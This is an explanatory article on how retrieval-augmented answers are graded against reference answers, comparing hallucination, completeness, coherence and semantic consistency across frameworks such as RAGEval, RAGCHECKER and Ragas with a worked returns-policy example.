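# Hallucination, completeness, coherence and semantic consistency as criteria for grading retrieval-augmented answers

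## What does it mean to grade a retrieval-augmented answer against a reference?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched from a document collection. Companies use RAG to answer questions from their own policies, tickets and chat logs. It is also common in medicine and law, where facts can change faster than developers retrain their models. To test a RAG system, evaluators ask it a list of questions. They grade each answer it writes, called the response, by comparing it with a reference answer that they accept as correct (also called the "ground truth" or "gold answer").

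Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, divide the comparison into four criteria. The grader checks whether the answer contradicts the reference (hallucination), leaves out content from it (completeness), is logically ordered and fluent (coherence), and has the same meaning as the reference, even if the wording differs (semantic consistency). Their method, ConsJudge, trains a language model to do this grading. All four criteria depend on earlier choices, starting with which texts the grader is given.

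### From question to response

A RAG system has a retriever and a generator. Developers first cut the documents into short chunks and run each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts close in meaning get vectors close together. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector, and the retriever picks the handful of chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. The system puts these chunks and the question into a prompt, and the generator, an ordinary language model, writes the response. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical pipeline, to which developers may add steps such as rewriting the query or reranking the passages.

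A system can retrieve documents by keyword search instead of embeddings, and this choice affects the grade. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 500 questions over about 500,000 synthetic company documents, with GPT-5.4 writing all the responses. With keyword search, 68.8% of the responses were correct, compared with 51.4% for vector search. The grade therefore partly measures the retriever, and nobody can tell from the response alone which part of the system needs fixing.

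A grader can work from up to four texts: the question, the retrieved passages, the response and the reference answer. Published methods differ in which they use. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, omit the reference, reasoning that people building a RAG system usually have none. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, use all four. Liu and colleagues give their grader the question, the reference and the candidate responses but not the passages, so it cannot tell when the passages don't support a response.

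The discussion below uses an invented example in which a customer of an online shop asks how to return an order. The reference answer is "Unused items can be returned free within 30 days for a refund to the original card." It has four key points, or facts that a complete response must contain: the items must be unused, the return is free, the limit is 30 days, and the refund goes to the original card. The retrieved passages state the same four facts and don't mention gift cards.

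### Passages or reference as the yardstick

Whether the grader compares a correct response with the passages or with the reference matters mainly when the two disagree. If the retriever had returned last year's policy page instead, with a 60-day limit, a response giving 60 days would match its passages perfectly but contradict the reference.

Models often answer wrongly when given outdated documents, even on questions they can answer correctly without them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where accepted knowledge had reversed, and gave models genuine but outdated evidence. They counted only questions a model had answered correctly without any document. With the outdated evidence, Llama got 30% of those questions wrong and Qwen 37%, and the rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told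 the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 74 of 83 medical questions wrongly after seeing a single outdated document, though it had answered all 83 correctly without one. Most of these wrong answers presumably repeat what the document recommended, so a grader that checks only against the passages would mark them as well supported.

The passages can also contradict each other. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built questions from facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B received seven passages, one with the current answer and six that were only on a similar topic, and it answered perfectly 92.6% of the time. When an outdated passage replaced one of those six, the figure fell to 79.8% and incorrect or misleading responses rose from 4.6% to 15.9%, even though the current answer was still in the prompt.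 Checking an answer for support in the passages can't distinguish the current answer from the outdated one here, because each has a passage that supports it.

A response can also match the reference without help from the passages, because a language model retains a lot from its training. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The expected answer is CERN. A passage about mistyped addresses and moved pages is on topic but does not contain the answer, yet a model might still reply "CERN" from memory and match the reference. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the study behind that example, found that the leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the passages did not contain enough information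 to answer the question. Some of those passages still helped by filling gaps in the model's knowledge, so not all of these correct answers came from memory alone.

Ru and colleagues call a correct claim that no passage supports "self-knowledge", and they prefer a low share of it where the generator is supposed to rely on the passages. The grading prompt in *Demo* (2025), a study of RAG for long COVID, counts an answer as unfaithful if it goes beyond the passages, even if it is true. For example, an answer on the dangers of nuclear energy that cites Chernobyl is unfaithful if the passages cover only the Three Mile Island accident. That seems right for a doctor or a lawyer who has to check the source, but a shopper returning a jacket mostly wants the correct rule.

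The reference is not automatically the safer yardstick. People or models write references from some set of documents, and they miss things. Sun and colleagues treat theirs as "revisable hypotheses": when a system turns up a document outside the accepted set, three language models vote on whether the question requires it, and if the set changes, the pipeline regenerates the reference. (Their public leaderboard keeps the original references within each release, so that scores stay comparable.)

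A reference can also record what the documents support rather than what is true about the subject. Maiztegui and colleagues asked some questions that the documents could not answer, with "Insufficient information to answer this question" as the reference. One model, whose retrieved passage was about flood protection, replied with three functions of the human respiratory system. The functions were correct, but the answer failed the test because the documents did not support it.

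### Claims, key points and entailment

A response of any length tends to mix right and wrong material and to leave something out, so many frameworks grade it in pieces. A claim is one checkable statement taken from a response or a reference answer. "Returns of unused items are free, and you have 60 days" contains one claim about cost and one about time, and only the one about time is wrong. Key points come from the reference alone. *RAGEval* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to distil each reference into key points, typically three to five, and then to sort each one by whether the response covers it, contradicts it or does neither. Sun and colleagues attach a similar list of facts to every question. For some questions they add negative statements, which catch the error a system would make if it retrieved the wrong document.

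Graders test these pieces for entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Many claims are neither entailed nor contradicted. The returns reference entails "you can send back an unused jacket on day 12 at no charge" and contradicts "return postage costs £5". Neither the reference nor the passages settle whether "gift cards cannot be returned" is true, although the shop may well have such a rule.

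Entailment requires more than a good guess. Joren and colleagues, who use a closely related test, note that "Bob lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If we also know that Bob took a train from Paris to Marseille, the answer is almost certainly France.

To find errors and additions, a grader checks each claim in the response against the reference. To find omissions, it checks whether the response covers each key point in the reference. The response "You can return unused items" passes the check for errors but covers only one of four key points.

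A score can change greatly depending on how the grader treats undecided claims, which the passages neither support nor contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results from DeepEval, a grading tool that counts a response as faithful if it does not contradict the passages. Faithfulness ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across the retrieval strategies, but was 0.978 with no passages, because there was nothing to contradict. Es and colleagues instead require the passages to support each statement, so under their rule responses written without passages should score close to zero.

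### Judges, scores and choices

Grading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly use a judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. The judge's prompt contains the texts to compare, the criterion and the form the verdict should take. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends including a reference answer, because without one the judge relies more on its own knowledge and on how plausible the response sounds. For example, return limits of 30 and 60 days are equally plausible, so a judge given neither the reference nor the retrieved passages has no basis for deciding which is correct.

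*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives the usual names for scoring a single response (pointwise), comparing two (pairwise) and comparing a whole list (listwise). Liu and colleagues use the listwise form. Their judge receives all the candidate responses together with the reference and picks the best and the worst. They argue that scoring each response separately misses the differences between them. Picking the best and the worst also gives them the pairs of better and worse responses they need to train a RAG system later.

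A grader asked to choose the best of four responses will pick one even if all four are wrong, and the choice alone doesn't show that. Es and colleagues warn that the order of the answers can also influence the result. The remedy in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* is to run each pairwise comparison twice with the order swapped, and to declare a tie or call in a human if the preference flips. A forced choice also produces a winner when two responses are nearly equal. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap, where the verdicts look decisive even though the two responses get nearly the same average scores when graded separately. This would probably happen with two replies to the returns question that both cover all four key points, but where one is slightly chattier.

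Separate scores avoid the forced choice, but a single overall score can hide what went wrong. With one judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives one whole number from 0 to 100 covering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. A reply with the incorrect 60-day limit and a reply that leaves out the refund to the original card could both get 75. The customer who trusts the 60-day limit may miss the deadline and lose the money, while the other customer has to ask where the refund will go.

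Averaging scores over many questions can also hide differences between systems. *CRAG* (2024) scores a perfect answer 1, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. A system that is perfect on half the questions and incorrect on the other half averages zero, the same as a system that always replies "I don't know". The ranking of systems can also depend on which grade the evaluator looks at. In Sun and colleagues' test, keyword search scored higher on correctness than an agent that explored the files with shell commands (68.8% to 60.6%), but lower on completeness (56.0% to 61.1%).

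## What does each of the four criteria ask, and where do they overlap?

Dividing a grade into criteria helps only if each criterion measures something the others miss. The four criteria that Liu and colleagues use overlap a good deal, partly because of their wording and partly for logical reasons. Coherence overlaps least, because a grader can judge it without the reference answer.

### The definitions and where they came from

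Liu and colleagues define hallucination as contradicting the reference answer, completeness as containing as much of the reference answer's relevant information as possible, coherence as being logically consistent and fluent, and semantic consistency as having the same meaning as the reference answer, even if the wording differs.

In the returns example, a reply that gives a 60-day limit contains a hallucination, and the reply "You can return unused items" is incomplete. The following reply shares few words with the reference but is semantically consistent with it: "You have 30 days to send back anything you haven't used. It costs nothing, and the money goes back on the card you paid with." Swapping its two sentences would keep all the facts but make the reply less coherent, because readers would reach "It costs nothing" before knowing what "it" refers to.

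Completeness and hallucination come from RAGEval, the framework by Zhu and colleagues. RAGEval's third measure, irrelevance, counts the key points that a response neither covers nor contradicts, so it measures omissions rather than irrelevant material.

Liu and colleagues dropped irrelevance and added coherence and semantic consistency. They also replaced the list of key points with the whole reference answer, so their judge has to identify the essential facts.

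### The wording in the prompt

The prompt that Liu and colleagues give their judge defines the criteria slightly differently from the paper's text. Coherence and semantic consistency are much the same, but the other two definitions each have an extra phrase. The prompt defines hallucination as information that contradicts the reference, then adds "it is an incorrect answer to the question". Its definition of completeness ends with "it did not fully answer the question correctly".

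A reply to the returns question that gives the shop's opening hours contradicts nothing in the reference, so it isn't a hallucination by the main definition, but it counts as one by the added phrase because it answers the question incorrectly. A reply of "I don't know" raises a similar problem. *CRAG* avoids this by labelling both wrong and irrelevant information "incorrect" and using a separate label, "missing", for refusals, empty responses and requests to clarify the question.

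The phrase added to completeness brings errors into a criterion meant to measure omissions. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues' RAGEval also counts a key point as covered only if the response represents it correctly, so a reply with the wrong time limit loses that key point but keeps credit for the other three. But a judge given the wording "did not fully answer the question correctly" could reasonably mark the whole answer incomplete because of one error, and the same mistake would then count fully under both criteria.

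Liu and colleagues gave their human annotators the same instructions as the judge, so agreement between the judge and the annotators can't show whether either distinguished between the criteria.

The judge prompt in *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026), a study of RAG design, has separate 1–5 scales for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy measures whether the candidate's "stated facts" are correct compared with the reference, and completeness measures what fraction of the reference's content the candidate covers. Only stated facts count towards accuracy, so omissions don't lower that score. For example, a candidate that correctly says "You can return unused items" but leaves out most of the reference should get 5 for accuracy and 1 for completeness.

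But clear wording only helps if the judge follows it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges, cites evidence that they often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. They also weight some criteria more heavily than others without being told to.

Frameworks also disagree about what a complete answer should contain. *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (2024) defines a complete answer as one that provides all the information needed to answer the user's question. A shopper who asks how to return an order may not need to know which card will get the refund, so a reply that leaves this out could be complete by that definition even if it covers only three of the four key points in the reference answer.

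The two definitions are more similar when the question spells out what it wants. In *RAGProbe*, Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024) tested five open-source RAG systems with questions that each combined several others. One question covered where the 1924 Winter Olympics took place, who produced a track on an album and who was the first member of baseball's 50 home run club. A response counts as complete only if it answers every part. The systems failed on 78% of such questions when the answers were in one document and 91% when they were spread over several, although a response could also fail for reasons other than incompleteness.

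### Which criteria imply others

Liu and colleagues do not say how closely a response must match the reference to be semantically consistent with it. The strictest reading is that the two texts entail each other. Write R for the response and G for the reference, and take each direction separately:

- If R entails G, everything in the reference follows from the response. The response therefore covers every key point, and it is fully complete.
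- If G entails R, every claim in the response must be true whenever the reference is true. The response therefore cannot contradict the reference (provided that the reference does not contradict itself).

On this reading, a response with perfect semantic consistency also gets full marks for completeness and has no hallucinations, so a grader doesn't need to check those two separately.

A response can be complete and contradict nothing in the reference without having the same meaning. For example, it could give all four facts about returns and then add "gift cards cannot be returned", which the reference does not entail. Of the four criteria, only strict semantic consistency penalises additions like this. Liu and colleagues' judge works without the retrieved passages, so it has no other way to catch invented additions of this kind.

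Completeness and hallucination are mostly independent. The answer "I don't know" covers none of the reference but doesn't contradict it. A reply that gives three correct facts but a 60-day limit instead of 30 covers most of the reference and contradicts part of it. However, a response that covers every key point can contradict the reference only by contradicting itself, for example by giving a limit of 30 days in one sentence and 60 in another. Because such a response is logically inconsistent, it should lose marks for coherence too. RAGEval can't record this case because it puts each key point into exactly one group.

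These implications apply only to perfect scores. A judge may well treat semantic consistency as a matter of degree. The reply with three correct facts and a 60-day limit then looks closer to the reference than "You can return unused items", which has only one of the facts, although only the first reply contradicts the reference. A high but imperfect score for semantic consistency could therefore come from a harmless addition, a small omission or a serious error.

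Correctness and completeness grades tended to rise together in one study. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) used a Llama 70B judge to score six RAG systems on 4,719 biomedical questions. Two of its five scores use the reference answer. "Answer correctness" measures factual accuracy, and "information recall" measures how much of the reference's essential information the response captures. The average correlation between these two scores was 0.756, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together.

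Muhamed takes this as a sign that the scores work as intended, since fuller answers are often more accurate too. It could also mean that the judge doesn't distinguish well between the two criteria. The same model gave both scores from the same three texts (the passages, the response and the reference), so its overall assessment of a response could easily have affected both.

The judge seems to have distinguished answer correctness from information recall to some extent. Answer correctness gives a weight of 0.7 to an exact match with the reference and 0.3 to the judge's score. No response scored above 0.307 overall, so exact matching contributed almost nothing. Dividing each system's average by 0.3 therefore gives the judge's own correctness score, which ranged from roughly 61 to 73 out of 100. Information recall averaged 42 to 58 and was lower than correctness for every system, so the judge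 apparently found more omissions than errors.

### What semantic consistency adds

Liu and colleagues include semantic consistency so that a judge does not mark down a response for expressing the right answer in different words. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about how much greater 55% of 40 is than 4/5 of 25. The reference is simply "(C)", the letter of the option "2". One candidate works out that the numbers are 22 and 20 and gives a difference of 2, but never mentions the letter. Another starts with "(C)" and then gives a difference of 1. A string match gives the point to the second candidate. Liu and colleagues' trained judge chose the first, citing semantic consistency. (It needed the question to do so, because "(C)" means nothing without the list of options.)

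Completeness and hallucination would also protect paraphrases if the judge applied them to meaning rather than wording. In RAGEval, Zhu and colleagues already require only that the response "semantically covers" a key point. Under the correctness criterion, Muhamed tells the judge not to penalise differences in phrasing when the factual meaning is the same. Unless the judge applies the strict reading and penalises additions, semantic consistency is therefore more an instruction for comparing the two texts than a fourth property of the response. The instruction is useful when a judge would otherwise tend to match words.

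Semantic consistency is also easy to confuse with coherence. *RAGProbe* uses the name "correctness" for its closest measure to semantic consistency, which requires the response to match the expected answer exactly or paraphrase it closely. Its "consistency" measure combines agreement with the expected answer and logical coherence. Liu and colleagues also blur the distinction when they pair semantic consistency with coherence in a single prompt. They describe the pair as evaluating "the logical coherence and fluency of the response", which leaves out the comparison with the reference.

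### How graders rate coherence

Coherence is how well the parts of a response fit together, so a grader needs only the response to judge it. Human graders usually rate it on a Likert scale, a short numbered scale with a description for each point. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a five-point scale in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A response gets 1 if it has no logical structure, 3 if the structure is acceptable with occasional inconsistencies, and 5 if it has a logical flow and coherent paragraphs. Three people rate each response, and the researchers average the scores.

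People seem to agree on coherence nearly as well as on more factual criteria. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, for four human ratings. Kappa was lowest for coherence, at 0.74, and highest for completeness, at 0.80. However, the coherence ratings partly reflect how readable the retrieved passages were, so they don't measure the response alone.

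Prompts for judges vary more. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), the judge sees only the response and rates its structure and organisation from 0 to 5. In *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees* (2026), the judge also sees the question and scores the logical connections between the parts of the answer from 0 to 100. That prompt has a separate "logicality" score for how logically the answer responds to all parts of the question. An answer that skips part of the question would presumably lose marks for logicality, so this score overlaps with completeness.

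The main difficulty in grading coherence is keeping factual accuracy out of the score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a pairwise fluency prompt that tells the judge not to penalise a casual style or false or implausible claims. The coherence prompt in *K-COMP* (2025), a study of medical RAG, instead requires a coherent answer to "align with the correct answer", and gives the judge that answer. A clear, well-organised but wrong answer would therefore lose marks for coherence, so the score partly duplicates the check for hallucination.

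CCRS departs even further from the usual meaning of coherence. To measure "contextual coherence", Muhamed gives the judge the response and the retrieved passages, but not the question or the reference. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the response follows from the passages without contradicting them. This is much closer to faithfulness, the share of a response's claims that the passages support.

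The results also look more like a measure of support than of writing. Two systems that used the Mistral 7B model to write responses averaged about 88, while four that used Llama models averaged 68 to 71. The Llama systems got a score of zero on 17–23% of their responses, compared with 4% for the Mistral systems. It is hard to believe that Llama's prose was completely incoherent that often, and Muhamed attributes the zeros to hallucinations and contradictions of the passages. (The judge also gives zero when there is no response at all, but a missing response would get zero for relevance to the question too, and fewer than 5% did.)

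Even so, contextual coherence had a correlation of only 0.304 with the faithfulness score from RAGCHECKER, which checks claims one at a time. Muhamed did not compare either score with human grades, so it is unclear which better reflects how well the passages support an answer.

The table compares the four criteria with the nearest measures elsewhere.

| Criterion | What the grader compares | What it ignores | Nearest measures in other frameworks |
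|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Claims in the response with the reference, to find contradictions | Omissions, additions that the reference does not settle, style | Hallucination (Zhu and colleagues); accuracy (*Three Sides of Retrieval*); answer correctness (Muhamed) |
| Completeness | Key points in the reference with the response, to find omissions | Additions, style | Completeness (Zhu and colleagues; Sivasothy and colleagues); information recall (Muhamed) |
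| Coherence | The parts of the response with one another | The reference, the passages, whether the claims are true | Structure coherence (Zhao and colleagues), but not contextual coherence (Muhamed) |
| Semantic consistency | The meaning of the whole response with that of the whole reference | Wording; also additions, unless the grader requires entailment both ways | Correctness (Sivasothy and colleagues) |

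### Does coherence matter in RAG?

Liu and colleagues wrote eight versions of their judge prompt: one for each criterion, two for pairs, one for three criteria and one for all four. The three-criterion version omits coherence because they consider it "less relevant in the RAG scenario" than the others, though they don't elaborate.

Coherence still affects their results. They use the version with all four criteria to pick responses for training a RAG system. On two of their six test sets, another model grades the finished system by averaging ratings of one to three stars for accuracy, informativeness, fluency, logicality and harmlessness. Fluency and logicality, which together largely overlap with coherence, make up two-fifths of the grade. A completely wrong reply that is logical, well written and harmless would get one star each for accuracy and informativeness and three for each of the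 others, for an average of 2.2 out of 3.

A better argument for leaving coherence out is that nearly all answers now score well on it. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025), which is about text simplification, argues that fluency scores have become less informative because leading models rarely write disfluent text. Even small models can get top scores. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a judge scored 960 responses for coherence, none of them RAG answers, with 80 in each of twelve settings. In seven of the settings, all 80 responses got 100 out of 100. The judge was also slightly inconsistent. In 195 pairs, both the question and the answer were the same, yet two of these pairs received different scores, 10 points apart in one and 20 in the other. When most responses get full marks, a few such inconsistencies can account for much of the difference between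 two systems.

Coherence scores in RAG also fall in a narrow range, though not as narrow. Zhao and colleagues compared 32 systems, with and without retrieval, and found that average coherence ranged only from 4.15 to 4.85 out of 5, while the share of hallucinated claims ranged from 12.8% to 38.2%. They counted claims that the reference documents don't support as hallucinated.

Retrieval can reduce hallucination while making answers less coherent. Qwen3-8B without retrieval scored 4.72 for coherence. Giving it retrieved documents in the standard way reduced hallucinated claims from 38.2% to 32.6%, but also reduced coherence to 4.15, the lowest score of all. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to models often inserting retrieved facts clumsily and breaking up their own line of reasoning. In one of their examples, an answer about how the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey affected economic growth puts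 the two growth rates, 5.2% and 2.8%, in brackets straight after the word "earthquake", in a sentence about economic disruption in general. The figures are correct and are what the user asked for, but the sentence doesn't identify the first as a projection and the second as the result.

In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 500 questions, raising the weight of the retrieved documents from 0.2 to 1.0 increased factual accuracy from 67.1% to 81.5% but reduced coherence from 92.3% to 66.3%. Part of that fall may come from self-contradiction rather than awkward prose, because the test also checked for conflicting statements caused by differences between the documents and the model's memory. Stronger models probably handle this better than GPT-4o did. Still, if retrieval damages coherence, it seems odd to call coherence less relevant to RAG. Coherence may be less important than accuracy, but a developer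 who looks only at accuracy would miss this side effect.

### Can good writing raise a factual grade?

Coherence can also affect a grade even when it is not one of the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that LLM judges in medicine may reward fluent text despite factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

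Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether LLM judges keep criteria like these apart. They sorted common criteria into 11 quality aspects and designed 18 types of change to a text, each aimed at a particular aspect. If a judge keeps the criteria apart, a change that damages only fluency should lower the text's fluency score but not its score for factual accuracy. The models they tested did confuse the criteria. Those models are now old, and it is unclear how large the effect is for current judges grading RAG answers.

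Even a small effect of structure on a judge's factual grades could matter in RAG, because answers written without evidence can be very well organised. Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 300 questions from memory alone, and human raters found 96.8% of the answers grammatically coherent and 89.4% structurally valid. In their main comparison, Qwen3-8B without retrieval was more coherent than all nine RAG systems built on it, but it also hallucinated the most. A judge influenced by good structure would therefore favour the version without retrieval.

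## How are hallucination and completeness turned into numbers?

Frameworks that grade a response in pieces need a formula to turn the separate verdicts into a score. Some published formulas count facts in the reference and others count claims in the response, and the frameworks check these against different texts. The same response can therefore get a hallucination score of 0% in one framework and 20% in another without either judge making a mistake.

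### RAGEval counts key points

RAGEval counts only facts in the reference. Once a language model has extracted the key points, Zhu and colleagues prompt a judge with the question, the response and the list. For each key point, the judge quotes the closest fragment of the response, writes a brief analysis and picks one of three labels:

- "Relevant" means that the response contains the main information in the key point and agrees with it.
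- "Wrong" means that the response has something on the subject, but it is incorrect or contradicts the key point.
- "Irrelevant" means that the response has nothing on the subject.

In one of the prompt's examples, the key point is that a bank's income from wealth management fees fell by 21.6%, but the response gives 20.7%, so the correct label is "wrong". The judge should use this label only for specific conflicts and label missing content "irrelevant". The standard for coverage is looser, since a response can leave out minor details of a key point and still be labelled "relevant".

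Suppose that the reference has *n* key points, and that the response covers *c* of them, contradicts *w* and does neither for the remaining *m*. The three scores are then:

- Completeness = *c* / *n*
- Hallucination = *w* / *n*
- Irrelevance = 1 − completeness − hallucination = *m* / *n*

These formulas come from the March 2025 revision of the paper. The version that Zhu and colleagues published at the ACL conference that July has the same three measures. For the returns question, a reply that is correct except that it gives a 60-day limit scores 3/4 for completeness, 1/4 for hallucination and 0 for irrelevance. The reply "You can return unused items" scores 1/4 for completeness, 0 for hallucination and 3/4 for irrelevance.

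### The three scores always add up to 1

Each key point gets exactly one label, so the three scores always sum to 1. For example, GPT-4o's averages on the Chinese questions were 79.13%, 12.10% and 8.77%. A system can therefore raise its completeness score only if the other two fall by the same total.

A change in completeness, hallucination and irrelevance therefore shouldn't be counted as three separate improvements. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from two to five, Llama 3 8B's completeness on the English questions rose by 12.67 points. Hallucination fell by 5.49 points and irrelevance by 7.18, which add up to 12.67. The split still shows that slightly more of the gain came from fewer omissions than from fewer contradictions.

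A model can also get a lower hallucination score by addressing fewer key points. On the English questions, Llama 3 8B contradicted 15.12% of the key points and GPT-3.5 contradicted 15.72%, but Llama left out 21.27% of them, compared with 15.91% for GPT-3.5. Of the key points each model addressed, Llama contradicted 19.2% and GPT-3.5 contradicted 18.7%, which reverses their order, though both gaps are very small.

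Average completeness scores also mix different kinds of success. About 7.5% of the questions in the full dataset are unanswerable from the documents, and a complete response to one of these presumably states that the documents don't contain the answer. In one test on English medical questions, completeness was 98% on the unanswerable questions and 43% on those that required several steps of reasoning. A model could therefore raise its average completeness by declining to answer more often, if the test has enough unanswerable questions.

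RAGEval's most serious gap is that it doesn't count false claims that touch no key point. The denominator depends only on the reference, so a response could invent ten rules about gift cards, sale items and postage labels without changing any of its scores.

### RAGCHECKER counts claims in both directions

Ru and colleagues use one model to split both the response and the reference into claims (the extractor) and another to decide whether a given text entails each claim (the checker). In their experiments, Llama 3 70B did both jobs. Comparing the response with the reference in each direction gives the overall scores:

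- Precision is the share of the response's claims that the reference entails.
- Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the response entails.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

Recall is much the same idea as completeness in RAGEval. Precision has no equivalent there.

The checker also compares the response's claims with the retrieved passages. Each claim falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the reference entails it and whether a passage does.

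| | A passage entails the claim | No passage entails the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The reference entails the claim | Correct and supported | Self-knowledge |
| The reference does not entail the claim | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination |

Each score is that group's share of all the claims in the response. Precision is the sum of the top row, and faithfulness is the sum of the left column. Noise sensitivity has two versions, one for claims found in relevant passages and one for those found in irrelevant passages. A passage is relevant if it entails at least one claim in the reference.

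RAGCHECKER therefore defines hallucination differently from RAGEval. If the retriever returns last year's policy page and the response repeats its 60-day limit, RAGEval counts a hallucination because the limit contradicts the reference. RAGCHECKER counts noise sensitivity instead, because the claim appears in a retrieved document. This distinction is more useful to a developer, who then knows to fix the document collection or the retriever, but the customer has the wrong deadline either way.

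Ru and colleagues call a claim incorrect if the reference doesn't support it, even when the reference simply doesn't mention it. With GPT-4 as the generator and E5-Mistral, an embedding model, as the retriever, precision averaged 62.0%, so 38% of the claims counted as incorrect. Yet the retrieved passages supported 92.9% of the claims (the faithfulness score), and only 5.7% were hallucinations. The responses contained 12 claims on average, and many of the "incorrect" ones were probably accurate details that the reference leaves out.

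Ru and colleagues acknowledge that this problem arises because their scores don't distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims that it leaves undecided. They suggest that future versions could penalise the two differently. Until then, RAGCHECKER's precision penalises additions even when they are true, whereas RAGEval ignores even false ones.

The same ambiguity affects advice about improving a system. Ru and colleagues tried a prompt that told the generator to stick to the documents and use as much of their relevant, accurate information as possible. The generator then used 63.7% of the available reference claims, up from 59.2%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. They describe this as a tension between using information and resisting noise. Part of the rise in noise sensitivity could also come from useful detail that the references omit, which the scores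 can't separate from noise.

RAGCHECKER is more informative about omissions because it can show whether the retriever or the generator caused them. "Claim recall" is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the retrieved passages, and "context utilization" is the share of those retrieved claims that reach the response. For GPT-4 with E5-Mistral, claim recall was 83.5% and context utilization was 60.4%. The retriever therefore missed about 17% of the reference's claims, and the generator omitted roughly another 33%. A developer who wants more complete answers from this system should start with the generator.

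### Faithfulness without a reference

Without a reference answer, an evaluator can still compute the share of a response's statements that the retrieved passages support. Es and colleagues do this in Ragas with two prompts. The first gives a model the question and the response, and asks it to extract one or more statements from each sentence of the response. The model needs the question to turn a short reply such as "Yes, within 30 days" into a statement that makes sense on its own. The second prompt gives the model the statements and the passages, and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no verdict on each statement. Faithfulness is the share of statements that receive a yes.

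This formula is almost the same as RAGCHECKER's, but the checks may work differently. Ragas puts all the passages in one prompt, so the judge can combine them. RAGCHECKER defines a hallucination as an incorrect claim that no single chunk entails. Suppose one chunk contains "sale items follow the standard policy" and another contains "the standard limit is 30 days". The claim that sale items have a 30-day limit follows from the two together but from neither alone, so a strict check of each chunk would count it as unsupported.

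Completeness is harder to measure without a reference. The nearest score in Ragas is "answer relevance", which is meant to fall when an answer is incomplete or contains redundant information. A model writes several questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score is the average similarity between their embeddings and the embedding of the original question. In the returns example, "You can return unused items" would probably lead to questions such as "Can I return unused items?", which is quite close to the original question. The score could therefore be high even though the answer leaves out the deadline, the cost and the refund. Es and colleagues also designed the score to ignore whether the answer is true.

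### One response scored by each framework

A response might repeat the returns reference word for word and then add "Gift cards cannot be returned." The passages contain the four facts in the reference but don't mention gift cards. If the extractor finds one claim for each fact and one for the addition, the response has five claims.

In RAGEval, the judge checks only for the four key points and finds all of them, so completeness is 4/4, or 1, and hallucination is 0. In RAGCHECKER, recall is also 1, but the reference entails only four of the five claims, so precision is 4/5. No passage supports the fifth claim, about gift cards, either, so hallucination is 1/5 and faithfulness is 4/5.

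If one of the retrieved passages contains the rule about gift cards, the RAGEval scores stay the same. In RAGCHECKER, faithfulness rises to 1, hallucination falls to 0, and the claim counts toward noise sensitivity instead, which becomes 1/5. Precision stays at 4/5, even though the response correctly reports one of the shop's rules. The table also includes the two earlier replies, again assuming that the passages contain the same four facts as the reference.

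| Score | Gift-card rule added, no passage has it | Gift-card rule added, a passage has it | 60 days instead of 30 | "You can return unused items" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEval completeness | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| RAGEval hallucination | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| RAGEval irrelevance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| RAGCHECKER precision | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1 |
| RAGCHECKER recall | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| RAGCHECKER F1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
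| Faithfulness (RAGCHECKER and Ragas) | 4/5 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| RAGCHECKER noise sensitivity | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| RAGCHECKER hallucination | 1/5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

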